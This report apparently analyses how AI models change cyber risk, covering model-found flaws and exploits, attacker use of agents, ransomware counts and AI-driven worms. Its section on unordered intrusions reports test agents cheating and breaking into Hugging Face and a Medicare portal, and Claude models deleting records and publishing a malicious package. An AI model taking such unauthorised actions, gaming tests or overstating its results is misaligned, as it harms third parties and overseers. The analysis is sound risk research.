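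Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Mozilla's first scan with the model led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, of which 180 were for high-severity flaws, 80 for moderate ones and 11 for low ones. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, but it did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

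Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had identified 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were real and high or critical in severity. If the rest are similar, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 real flaws of that severity.

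By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by its Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and 94.2% of those were real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, including some that had not been independently checked. Most of the remaining candidates were still waiting for review.

The 94.2% of findings counted as real include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In May, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos to a single low-severity flaw. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*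 (2026) counted 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanner. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity and not yet assessed the other nine. The number of serious new flaws is therefore much smaller than the headline total, though still in the thousands.

### Writing exploits

AI models have improved even faster at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Some of those successes exploited the same flaws, and an attacker who controlled only the engine would still be confined to the browser's sandbox.

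OpenAI tested exploit-writing on a larger scale with GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained for security work and released to selected customers in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 with the same supporting software. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Cyber's exploits gave administrator-level access and used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

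| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits of Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 (Opus 4.6) | 181 (Mythos Preview) |
| Full control of a program, in about 7,000 runs on open-source code | 0 (Opus 4.6) | 10 (Mythos Preview) |
| Linux flaws exploited | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 948 (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| Score on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a given flaw | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) |

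Flaws that already have a patch are easier to exploit because the patch reveals where the flaw was. Mythos Preview chose 40 promising candidates from a list of 100 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40. In another test, AI-written exploits worked against 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

For systemic events, the most important question is whether a model can write an elite exploit like the one WannaCry and NotPetya used. Mythos Preview came close. Without human help, it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. But FreeBSD servers are far rarer than Windows computers, so a worm using this flaw could have infected relatively few machines.

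Mythos Preview was less successful against Linux, which is much more common. It found several kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Its successful Linux exploits were local, meaning that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. Nearly a dozen of them chained together two to four flaws. These results date from April. GPT-6 Cyber's success with Linux flaws in November doesn't establish whether AI can now exploit them remotely, since a local exploit can also give administrator access.

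### Are flaws sparse or dense?

The debate over whether developers can use up software flaws is much older than these models. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined how often people reported flaws in several operating systems and found no clear sign that the supply was shrinking. Publishing a flaw also alerts attackers to it, so Rescorla argued that finding and publishing one may do more harm than good if the supply is not shrinking and attackers would probably never have found it themselves.

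Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. Over the seven and a half years they studied, reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent. The decline was slow, as the median lifetime of such a flaw was at least 2.6 years.

In 2014, the security researcher Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes an attacker's job noticeably harder if the program has ten, but not if it has ten thousand, because the attacker will find another. The answer may differ between programs.

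A simple model shows what AI might change. Let S be the number of undiscovered flaws in a program, b the number that programmers add each year, and d the yearly rate at which searchers find and fix each one. Then

dS/dt = b − dS,

and the stock settles at b/d. A median lifetime of 2.6 years corresponds to a d of about 0.27. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, as some Glasswing partners reported, the median lifetime falls to about three months and the stock eventually falls to a tenth of its old level. The number of flaws found each year would at first be ten times as high, and would then fall back to b as the old flaws ran out.

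The model assumes that developers fix everything they find and that all flaws are equally easy to find. The second assumption is especially doubtful. One flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was 27 years old, so it was in the code for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Reports became less frequent even though this flaw, and probably many others, remained. A search can use up the flaws that current tools can find and still leave many others for a better tool to find.

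### What repeated scans show

Firefox is the best public test of this question because Mozilla has scanned it repeatedly with different models. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has argued that its defects are "finite" and that defenders can find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it has seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This supports Holley's argument because it suggests that the models are using up a supply of familiar flaws rather than uncovering a new kind.

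So far, each stronger model has found more flaws. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, only 41 of which came from outside reports. In May, Mozilla wrote that it hadn't "bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 high-severity flaws that earlier searches had missed or that had entered the code since. By November, the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on fixing flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

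The first Mythos scan found 180 high-severity flaws and GPT-6 Cyber found 81, but this drop doesn't show that fewer flaws remain, because the two searches used different models and probably different amounts of effort. Release totals are also hard to compare. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in the October release, fewer than in Firefox 150, but Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, which would spread the same number of fixes over more releases. A better test would run one model with a fixed budget on each new version and check whether it finds fewer flaws. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

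Counts for the whole industry have similar problems. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, endorsed a comment that 3% of all critical security bugs ever recorded had turned up in the previous month. Part of any such rise may come from changes in how bugs are recorded. In Firefox 150, three CVEs (entries in the main public catalogue of flaws) covered 316 bugs that Mozilla had found itself. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They warn against using CVE counts to measure security.

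Anthropic's total also grew faster in the autumn. VulnCheck recorded 26,153 candidates in early September, about 3,000 more than in May. By November, the total had risen by nearly 12,000 more. We can infer little about depletion from this, because Anthropic may have scanned new projects or used stronger models.

Curl may be the closest example of a program running out of flaws for AI to find. Researchers have examined it closely for years, and the small number of confirmed flaws could mean that few serious ones remain that current models can find. It could also mean that the reports were poor. A large program like Firefox, with millions of lines of constantly changing code, is probably much further from running out.

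Developers can also remove flaws without finding each one, which can help even when flaws are dense. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox with one type of attack, so Mozilla changed the design to block all attacks of that type. Mozilla's AI agents later tried that kind of escape many times and failed.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw only stops attackers who have found it or would have found it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw, and their results differ. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 publicly reported flaws,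 mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Flaws that a professional chooses to stockpile may be harder to find than publicly reported ones, which could explain much of the gap.

Overlap between searches also provides a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the total is about

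n₁n₂/m.

Suppose two searches of a program each find 100 flaws. If 50 of those flaws turn up in both searches, the program has about 200, and a determined developer could fix most of them. If only five turn up in both, it has about 2,000. RAND's low figure for overlap therefore suggests that flaws are dense, at least for experts like those who supplied its data.

AI probably increases the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Both may use the same model or similar ones, and will often begin with the same risky-looking files. Anthropic's public ledger lists 7,349 findings that it has reported or plans to report, and VulnCheck counted 1,654 of these marked as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, although VulnCheck treats duplicates as flaws that somebody else found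 first. The count therefore suggests that Claude models often find the same flaw more than once, even when Anthropic tries to spread them across different files, but it doesn't measure rediscovery by outsiders.

If attackers' models behave the same way, defenders who search first will remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found. Old stockpiles of flaws, like the NSA's, would also lose value faster. Exploits that need several flaws are especially fragile. If defenders have an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw, an exploit that needs three has a one-in-eight chance of surviving, unless the attacker can substitute other flaws.

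However, more overlap makes the capture formula less reliable. Two searches with similar models can find the same flaws because the models share blind spots, so the formula would underestimate the stock of flaws. An attacker with a different or better model might then find flaws that every defender has missed.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying its repair. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which weakens the custom of keeping details secret until a fix is ready. In open-source projects, the repair itself is often public before users receive it. Each flaw that defenders find can therefore become an N-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can exploit on unpatched systems, and a large burst of discovery creates many of them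 at once. Whether defenders gain overall then depends on patch deployment.

### New flaws in AI-written code

AI also helps write new software. This raises b in the model above if AI adds flaws faster than human programmers did. Pearce and colleagues (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2022) gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot 89 security-sensitive programming tasks and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models and found security flaws in 45% of their code samples.

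Neither result is a good estimate for AI-written code today. Both studies used tasks chosen because they were likely to produce mistakes, neither shows how often human programmers would have made the same mistakes, and current models are much better at programming. b also depends on how much code is written. If the number of flaws per line halves but AI helps people write four times as much code, b doubles.

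If b, the rate at which new flaws are added, doubled while search became ten times faster, the stock of flaws would settle at a fifth of its old level instead of a tenth. Developers can also scan code before they release it, and Mozilla plans to check each change to Firefox as it arrives. But this helps only people who run the scans. AI lets many people with little security experience publish software, and the flaws in their programs may remain until an attacker looks for them.

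### How quickly did other developers catch up?

Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other developers who build better general models should expect those models to gain the same skills. In May Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon produce models as capable as Mythos Preview.

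Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company made Mythos Preview's successor available to more customers through a security product by August 21, four and a half months after announcing Mythos Preview. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, within seven months of that announcement. It rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical under its own safety framework, one level above the previous model's High, and limited access to approved customers. The two companies' main exploit results come from different tests, so they don't show exactly when OpenAI matched Mythos Preview. But GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new high-severity flaws in a browser that Mythos had already searched, which suggests that OpenAI had matched it by November.

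Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse than non-public models at exploiting what they found.

Open-weight models matter more for misuse because their developers can't withdraw access or monitor what people do with them. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reported in late October that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox patches into exploits for older versions. GLM's developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company known for open-weight releases. Exploiting a patched flaw is easier than finding a new one and escaping a sandbox, so this isn't evidence that GLM 5.3 equals Mythos Preview. But it suggests that defenders had only about half a year after Mythos was announced before one of its more dangerous abilities spread.

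### What discovery implies for frequency and severity

In the short run, AI discovery of flaws probably raises the number of attacks people could carry out. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for remotely exploitable flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. More people can also afford to search. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, which let an attacker crash machines remotely. That is far less than Halstead and Righetti's lowest estimate for the cost of one elite exploit. Most flaws and exploits are well below elite level, so lower costs should first raise λ, the frequency of events.

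It is less clear how many of these opportunities attackers will use. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. That count excludes any flaws attackers found with their own models, which would do the most to raise the frequency of systemic cyber events.

Severity depends more on which flaws attackers find than on how many. A flaw can affect only the machines that run the software, and discovery doesn't change how many do. One remotely exploitable zero-day in Windows could therefore add more to the risk of an extreme event than a thousand flaws in obscure programs. Kovacs (2026) reports a Google analysis that found AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a machine from elsewhere. Worms need this kind of flaw to spread. However, the pattern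 may partly reflect which software people have used their models to examine.

Using up most of the dangerous flaws would make large events rarer, but not necessarily smaller. Suppose a widely used program has 20 flaws that could each support a worm, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average two flaws remain, and the chance that none remains is 12%. If defenders instead have a 99% chance of finding each flaw, the chance that none remains rises to 82%. Attackers would have to search much harder for the last one or two, but a worm that used one could still reach every machine running the program.

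Defenders have so far concentrated on the most widely used software, where the largest events would start. If that continues, discovery could reduce the rate of very large events more than the rate of small ones, which would raise α. This is less likely to work for shared components that volunteers maintain, such as Log4j. By May, several open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

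## Are AI agents already making cyber incidents more frequent?

An attack takes labour as well as an exploit. Someone has to pick a target, get in, find the valuable data among thousands of files, copy it and turn it into money. AI agents can now do much of this work, and criminals and spies have used them against dozens of organisations. It is less clear whether this has made incidents more frequent, because incident counts were already rising and rarely record how the attacker worked.

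### How cheaper labour could add attacks

Agents most easily take over the long, repetitive parts of an attack. An agent can list the machines a target exposes to the internet, look for weaknesses, try stolen passwords, move from one machine to the next and sort what it finds. People usually still choose the target, approve the riskier steps and collect the money.

Matthew Berninger, a cyber analyst at Marsh McLennan who used to do offensive work, told Actuarial Review that he often stopped mid-intrusion to look up an unfamiliar technology or programming language. A language model shortens those pauses. He said an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation", the insurers' word for accumulation.

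His numbers are illustrative. If agents cut the human time per attack to a fraction h of its old level, the same people can run 1/h times as many attacks, so a tenfold rise would require a 90% cut. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people supplied an estimated 10% to 20% of the effort. If their workload per attack fell to that share of its old level, the same team could run five to ten times as many attacks. This is an upper limit because it ignores the time people spend checking false results and dealing with failures.

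Ten times as many attacks need not cause ten times as much damage. An attack is worth attempting for profit if

pV > c,

where p is the chance of success, V the payoff and c the cost. A 5% chance of $20,000 is worth $1,000, so the attack makes no sense if the labour costs $3,000 but does if it costs $300. Cheap labour therefore adds targets that were previously not worth the trouble, and most of these will be small. That raises the number of small events more than the number of large ones.

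Suppliers are an exception, because one easy intrusion at a software provider can expose all of its customers. AI could also make each breach worse. Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter pointed out that in the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, only 265 of the attackers' 9,000 database queries returned personal information. AI might find the relevant data much faster.

### Documented attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of attackers using an AI agent. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

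Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The human operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise more than 20 intrusions at once.

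The group mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools. Its main problem was that Claude often overstated its results, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. People had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a wider range of attackers. It covered operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares four of these operations with the earlier campaign.

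| Operation | AI's part | People's part | Targets | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | 80–90% of tactical work | Chose targets, approved key steps | About 30 | A handful |
| Russian espionage | Rebuilt malware, ran phishing, carried out parts of intrusions | Chose targets, adjusted the workflows | More than 20 | Mail from at least 8 organisations |
| Data theft by an affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Nearly all of the work | Set the goals | One software provider | The provider and about 200 of its customers |
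| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Reconnaissance, flaw research, exploit writing | Built the workflows, took part in intrusions | About 50 | At least 3 |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Reconnaissance, exploit development, review of findings | One person ran the campaign | 42 | At least 14 |

The hacktivist case comes closest to Berninger's example. One person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into a third of the 42 targets. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform alone. Another actor attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by adapting one successful method to each.

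The ShinyHunters cases matter more for systemic events. One involved the provider with about 200 affected customers. In the other, an attacker used Claude to speed up an intrusion at another software company and took data from thousands of its customers. Both meet the broad definition of a systemic cyber event, but Anthropic gives no dollar losses for either, so we can't place them on the severity scale.

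These cases don't show how often such incidents happen, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and sees only what people do with Claude. Its figures for targets and breaches also combine different kinds of events, since a "target" may be an organisation that an attacker only scanned. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, as several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

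Other companies' findings are broadly consistent. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believes AI helped develop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their errors probably interfered with this plan, and the tool's developer issued a patch after Google reported the flaw. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack, so this could be a near miss, which loss databases would not record.

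Adding up the operations that AI and security companies report would count some of them twice, because the reports overlap. For example, Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic links that method to the Russian group in the table, which had compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, was more cautious, finding that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's later cases partly support this, as none depended on an entirely new kind of attack. But the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw, and the Chinese-speaking group's agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Attackers can also cause many more incidents with old methods if the labour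 is cheap enough.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to score well on the test, and no person had told them to attack the platform. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work independently. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts come from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and the non-profit Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' efforts to cheat and says that 700 agents joined it.

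Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from July 9 to 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, one database, internal credentials, and some server clusters and source code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it had released. A tampered release could have spread the incident to many other organisations.

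The known costs are modest. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of computing time on its investigation, worth an estimated $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). Some of that time may have come from computing that OpenAI had already set aside for research. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and the agents also breached four other services. Even if all this cost several times as much as OpenAI's computing, the total would probably be below £100 million, the level at which the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre starts to grade events.

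In a smaller breach on June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

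OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but didn't tell the Australian agency responsible until September 10, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI's email then went unnoticed for a day and a half. The consequences were mainly political and administrative: a government taskforce, a rapid review and more support for an AI safety law in 2027. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported in September that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

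Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four similar cases, in which Claude models entered real third-party systems during security tests. In one, a model deleted records belonging to a real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found no sign that any of these models had coordinated with other agents.

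Four cases in 481 million records is not a useful accident rate, because most of those records come from models without internet access. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though an agent that cheats on a test need not harm anyone outside. These incidents show that intrusions can now happen without anyone intending them. Such intrusions almost never happened a few years ago, so they add to the frequency of cyber incidents.

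### Have the counts risen?

Ransomware provides the most frequent data, and attacks have reached new highs. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks from July to September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August, the highest monthly total of the year.

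Comparitech's annual total rose 32%, from about 5,600 in 2024 to about 7,400 in 2025. The latest quarter was a record, about 42% above the average quarter of 2025. Because the midpoints of those two periods are more than 13 months apart, this is equivalent to growth of about 37% a year. That is only slightly faster than the 32% rise in 2025, and using a record quarter as the end point exaggerates the growth. The series shows no sudden jump, though AI may still be contributing, for instance by sustaining growth that would otherwise have slowed.

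Other measures were also rising before the first documented AI-run campaign. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, cites 1,113 reported data breaches in the country in 2024, up 25% from 893 in 2023. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It added about 185 a year in 2023 and 2024 and 245 in 2025, about a third more. Some additions are old flaws whose exploitation was only recently noticed. The rise came before Mythos Preview, and attackers had exploited hardly any of the published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. AI-written exploits for flaws that people found could matter more, but the catalogue doesn't record whether AI wrote an exploit.

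Some counts try to measure AI's part directly. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, collects several:

| Measure | Figures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reported AI incidents (MIT) | 179 in 2023, 307 in 2024, 453 in 2025 | Covers AI failures and harms of many kinds |
| AI-related cybercrime losses in the US (FBI) | $893 million in 2025 | Depends on victims noticing the AI |
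| Attacks by AI-enabled adversaries (CrowdStrike) | Up 89% | Existing attackers may simply have adopted AI |

The FBI figure is about 5% of the $16.6 billion in losses from all internet crime reported to it for 2024. CrowdStrike's figure could rise even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. For example, if groups that use AI carried out 20 of 100 attacks one year and 38 of 100 the next, their attacks would have risen by 90%.

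Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but AI isn't among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data. Allianz thinks this reflects the way insurers classify claims, so AI's absence from the list may not mean that it matters little.

None of these series measures systemic events well. Ransomware trackers count victims, usually without recording their losses, so a record quarter could consist entirely of small attacks. It could also include many victims of a single breach at a supplier. To test whether λ has risen, we would need a count of separate events above a fixed dollar loss, collected the same way before and after attackers began using agents.

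### Why AI's part is hard to see

Allianz says that most AI losses end up under cyber insurance, directors' liability or product liability. A company that loses data to an AI-run intrusion makes an ordinary cyber claim, and the claim form may not have a field for the attacker's tools. Allianz is developing a way to classify AI losses by cause. One category is "AI-accelerated" loss, in which AI increases the scale of existing harms such as fraud or hacking. Most of the attacks in Anthropic's reports would fall into this category.

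Victims often can't tell who or what caused an incident. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had already worked out that AI agents had carried out the intrusion. It still didn't know which model was responsible or who was behind it, even though it had detailed logs, used AI to analyse them, and had expertise that few victims have. It described an "attacker" and reported the incident to the police. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. If OpenAI hadn't made that connection, the best-known AI accident of the year might have been recorded as a crime by an unknown attacker.

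AI companies can see what an attacker asked a model to do, but only for their own models. Nobody else can see what an attacker asks an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. Attackers who use stolen accounts also hide their identity from the AI companies. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely through other people's access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

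Technical traces are also becoming less useful for working out who carried out an attack and whether they used AI. Investigators used to take a sophisticated, many-sided attack as evidence of a well-funded team. Anthropic says this no longer works, because one person with agents can produce the same traces. And since agents mostly use familiar methods, a fast and persistent human team may look much like an AI-run operation.

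Victims are most likely to notice AI when it is part of the deception. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after a fake video call tricked an employee in Hong Kong, and the role of AI was obvious afterwards. An agent that searches a database leaves no such sign, so official figures for AI-related crime probably count fraud much more completely than intrusions.

### Other reasons for the rise

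Ransomware counts can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Many trackers rely on the websites where gangs name victims, often because those victims haven't paid. If gangs attack 100 companies in a year and 40 pay, the other 60 might appear on the sites. If gangs attack 100 companies again the next year but only 25 pay, 75 might appear, and the count would rise by 25% with no increase in attacks. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that several prominent organisations recently rejected large demands, so fewer payments may partly explain the record counts. Gangs can also inflate the count by inventing victims or naming old ones again.

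Competition between gangs is another possible cause. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) describes two groups, The Gentlemen and Qilin, that are changing their tactics to outdo each other. It reports almost 3,000 attacks, while Comparitech counted 2,627 in the same quarter. That difference is larger than some of the increases security companies report, so comparisons make sense only within one tracker's data.

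The number of gangs is growing too. Davison reports that the ten largest groups' share of victims fell below half, a record low, while the number of victims reached a record high. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) also describes a growing number of groups. We would expect this if AI were making it easier for small groups to start, but police action against large gangs, or disputes inside them, would also scatter their members into smaller ones.

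The security company Dragos found that ransomware attacks on industry rose 11% in the third quarter of 2026. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) connects the attacks to flaws in edge devices, the equipment that links a company's network to the internet. Anthropic caught attackers using AI to look for flaws in this kind of equipment, so a connection to the industrial attacks is plausible, but no public evidence shows one.

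Better detection would also raise the number of recorded incidents. *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) reports a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims. That increase could come from more attacks, more thorough searches for attacks that victims had kept quiet, or both.

### Is skill what limits attackers?

Sceptics argue that skill was never the main constraint on attackers, and that a model that writes better exploits adds little if a convincing phone call is enough. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), from a company that helps victims of extortion, describes groups that don't need software flaws. They study law firms' websites, pick senior partners and trick them by telephone into giving up data. Coveware expected these groups to affect most of the 100 largest US law firms.

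Turning access into money may be harder than getting access. In *Is Everything We Know about Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Florêncio and Herley argued that criminals had far more stolen bank passwords than they could use. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a "mule", someone who receives the money and passes it on in a form that can't be reversed. The shortage of mules limited how much criminals could steal, however many passwords they had.

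Extortion has similar limits. Suppose a gang can break into 10 companies a week and has the staff to negotiate with 15. Agents that let it break into 100 would raise its paid extortions by half at most, unless it also found more negotiators and ways to launder the payments. Anthropic's cases partly support this view, because people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money even in highly automated operations.

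Willingness also limits how many attacks occur. Many people have the skill to attack companies but choose not to because they have legitimate work or fear prison, and AI does little to make them more willing.

The sceptics are probably right that agents won't multiply profitable extortion by ten in the near future, but their argument depends on AI helping only with technical work. Studying a law firm's partners and preparing a tailored approach to each is the kind of labour that agents make cheaper, and the Russian group in Anthropic's report already used AI to research and send its phishing emails. Attackers can also automate part of the financial side. The actor that attacked 30 AI companies ran software that opened verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces in bulk, for later use.

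Agents can also increase the number of attacks by reducing the work each one takes, even if no more people are willing to carry them out. Existing attackers can add smaller companies that weren't previously worth a week's work. Agents also make attacks possible for people who were willing but lacked the skill or staff.

The financial limits matter least for attackers who don't want money. Spies don't need money mules, and the hacktivist wanted to expose political opponents, so publishing the data was enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no use for a ransom. The criminals behind the Conficker worm stopped once it had become too conspicuous to be profitable, but attackers who don't want money are the least likely to stop for that reason. If AI leads to more attacks without a financial motive, the number of very destructive events could rise even while ransomware grows at its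 usual pace.

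## Could a worm that uses AI spread further than earlier worms?

Worms suit attackers who want to cause damage rather than make money, because a worm keeps spreading without further work from them. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits that its makers chose before releasing it. WannaCry relied on one Windows flaw, so patching that flaw kept it from breaking into a machine. A worm that runs an AI model could examine each machine it reaches, look for any weakness it can exploit, and write an attack for that weakness.

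A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there are k known weaknesses, each present on a share q of machines, independently of the others. A worm that can use all of them can infect a share

1 − (1 − q)^k

of machines. If q is 5%, a worm with one exploit can infect 5% of machines, while a worm that can use ten weaknesses can infect 40%. If everyone then patches one of the flaws, a worm that relied on it can infect nothing, but the worm with ten options can still infect 37%. The real gain would be smaller, because weaknesses tend to occur together on badly maintained machines and because the model will fail at some of the attacks it tries.

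### Speed, reach and resistance

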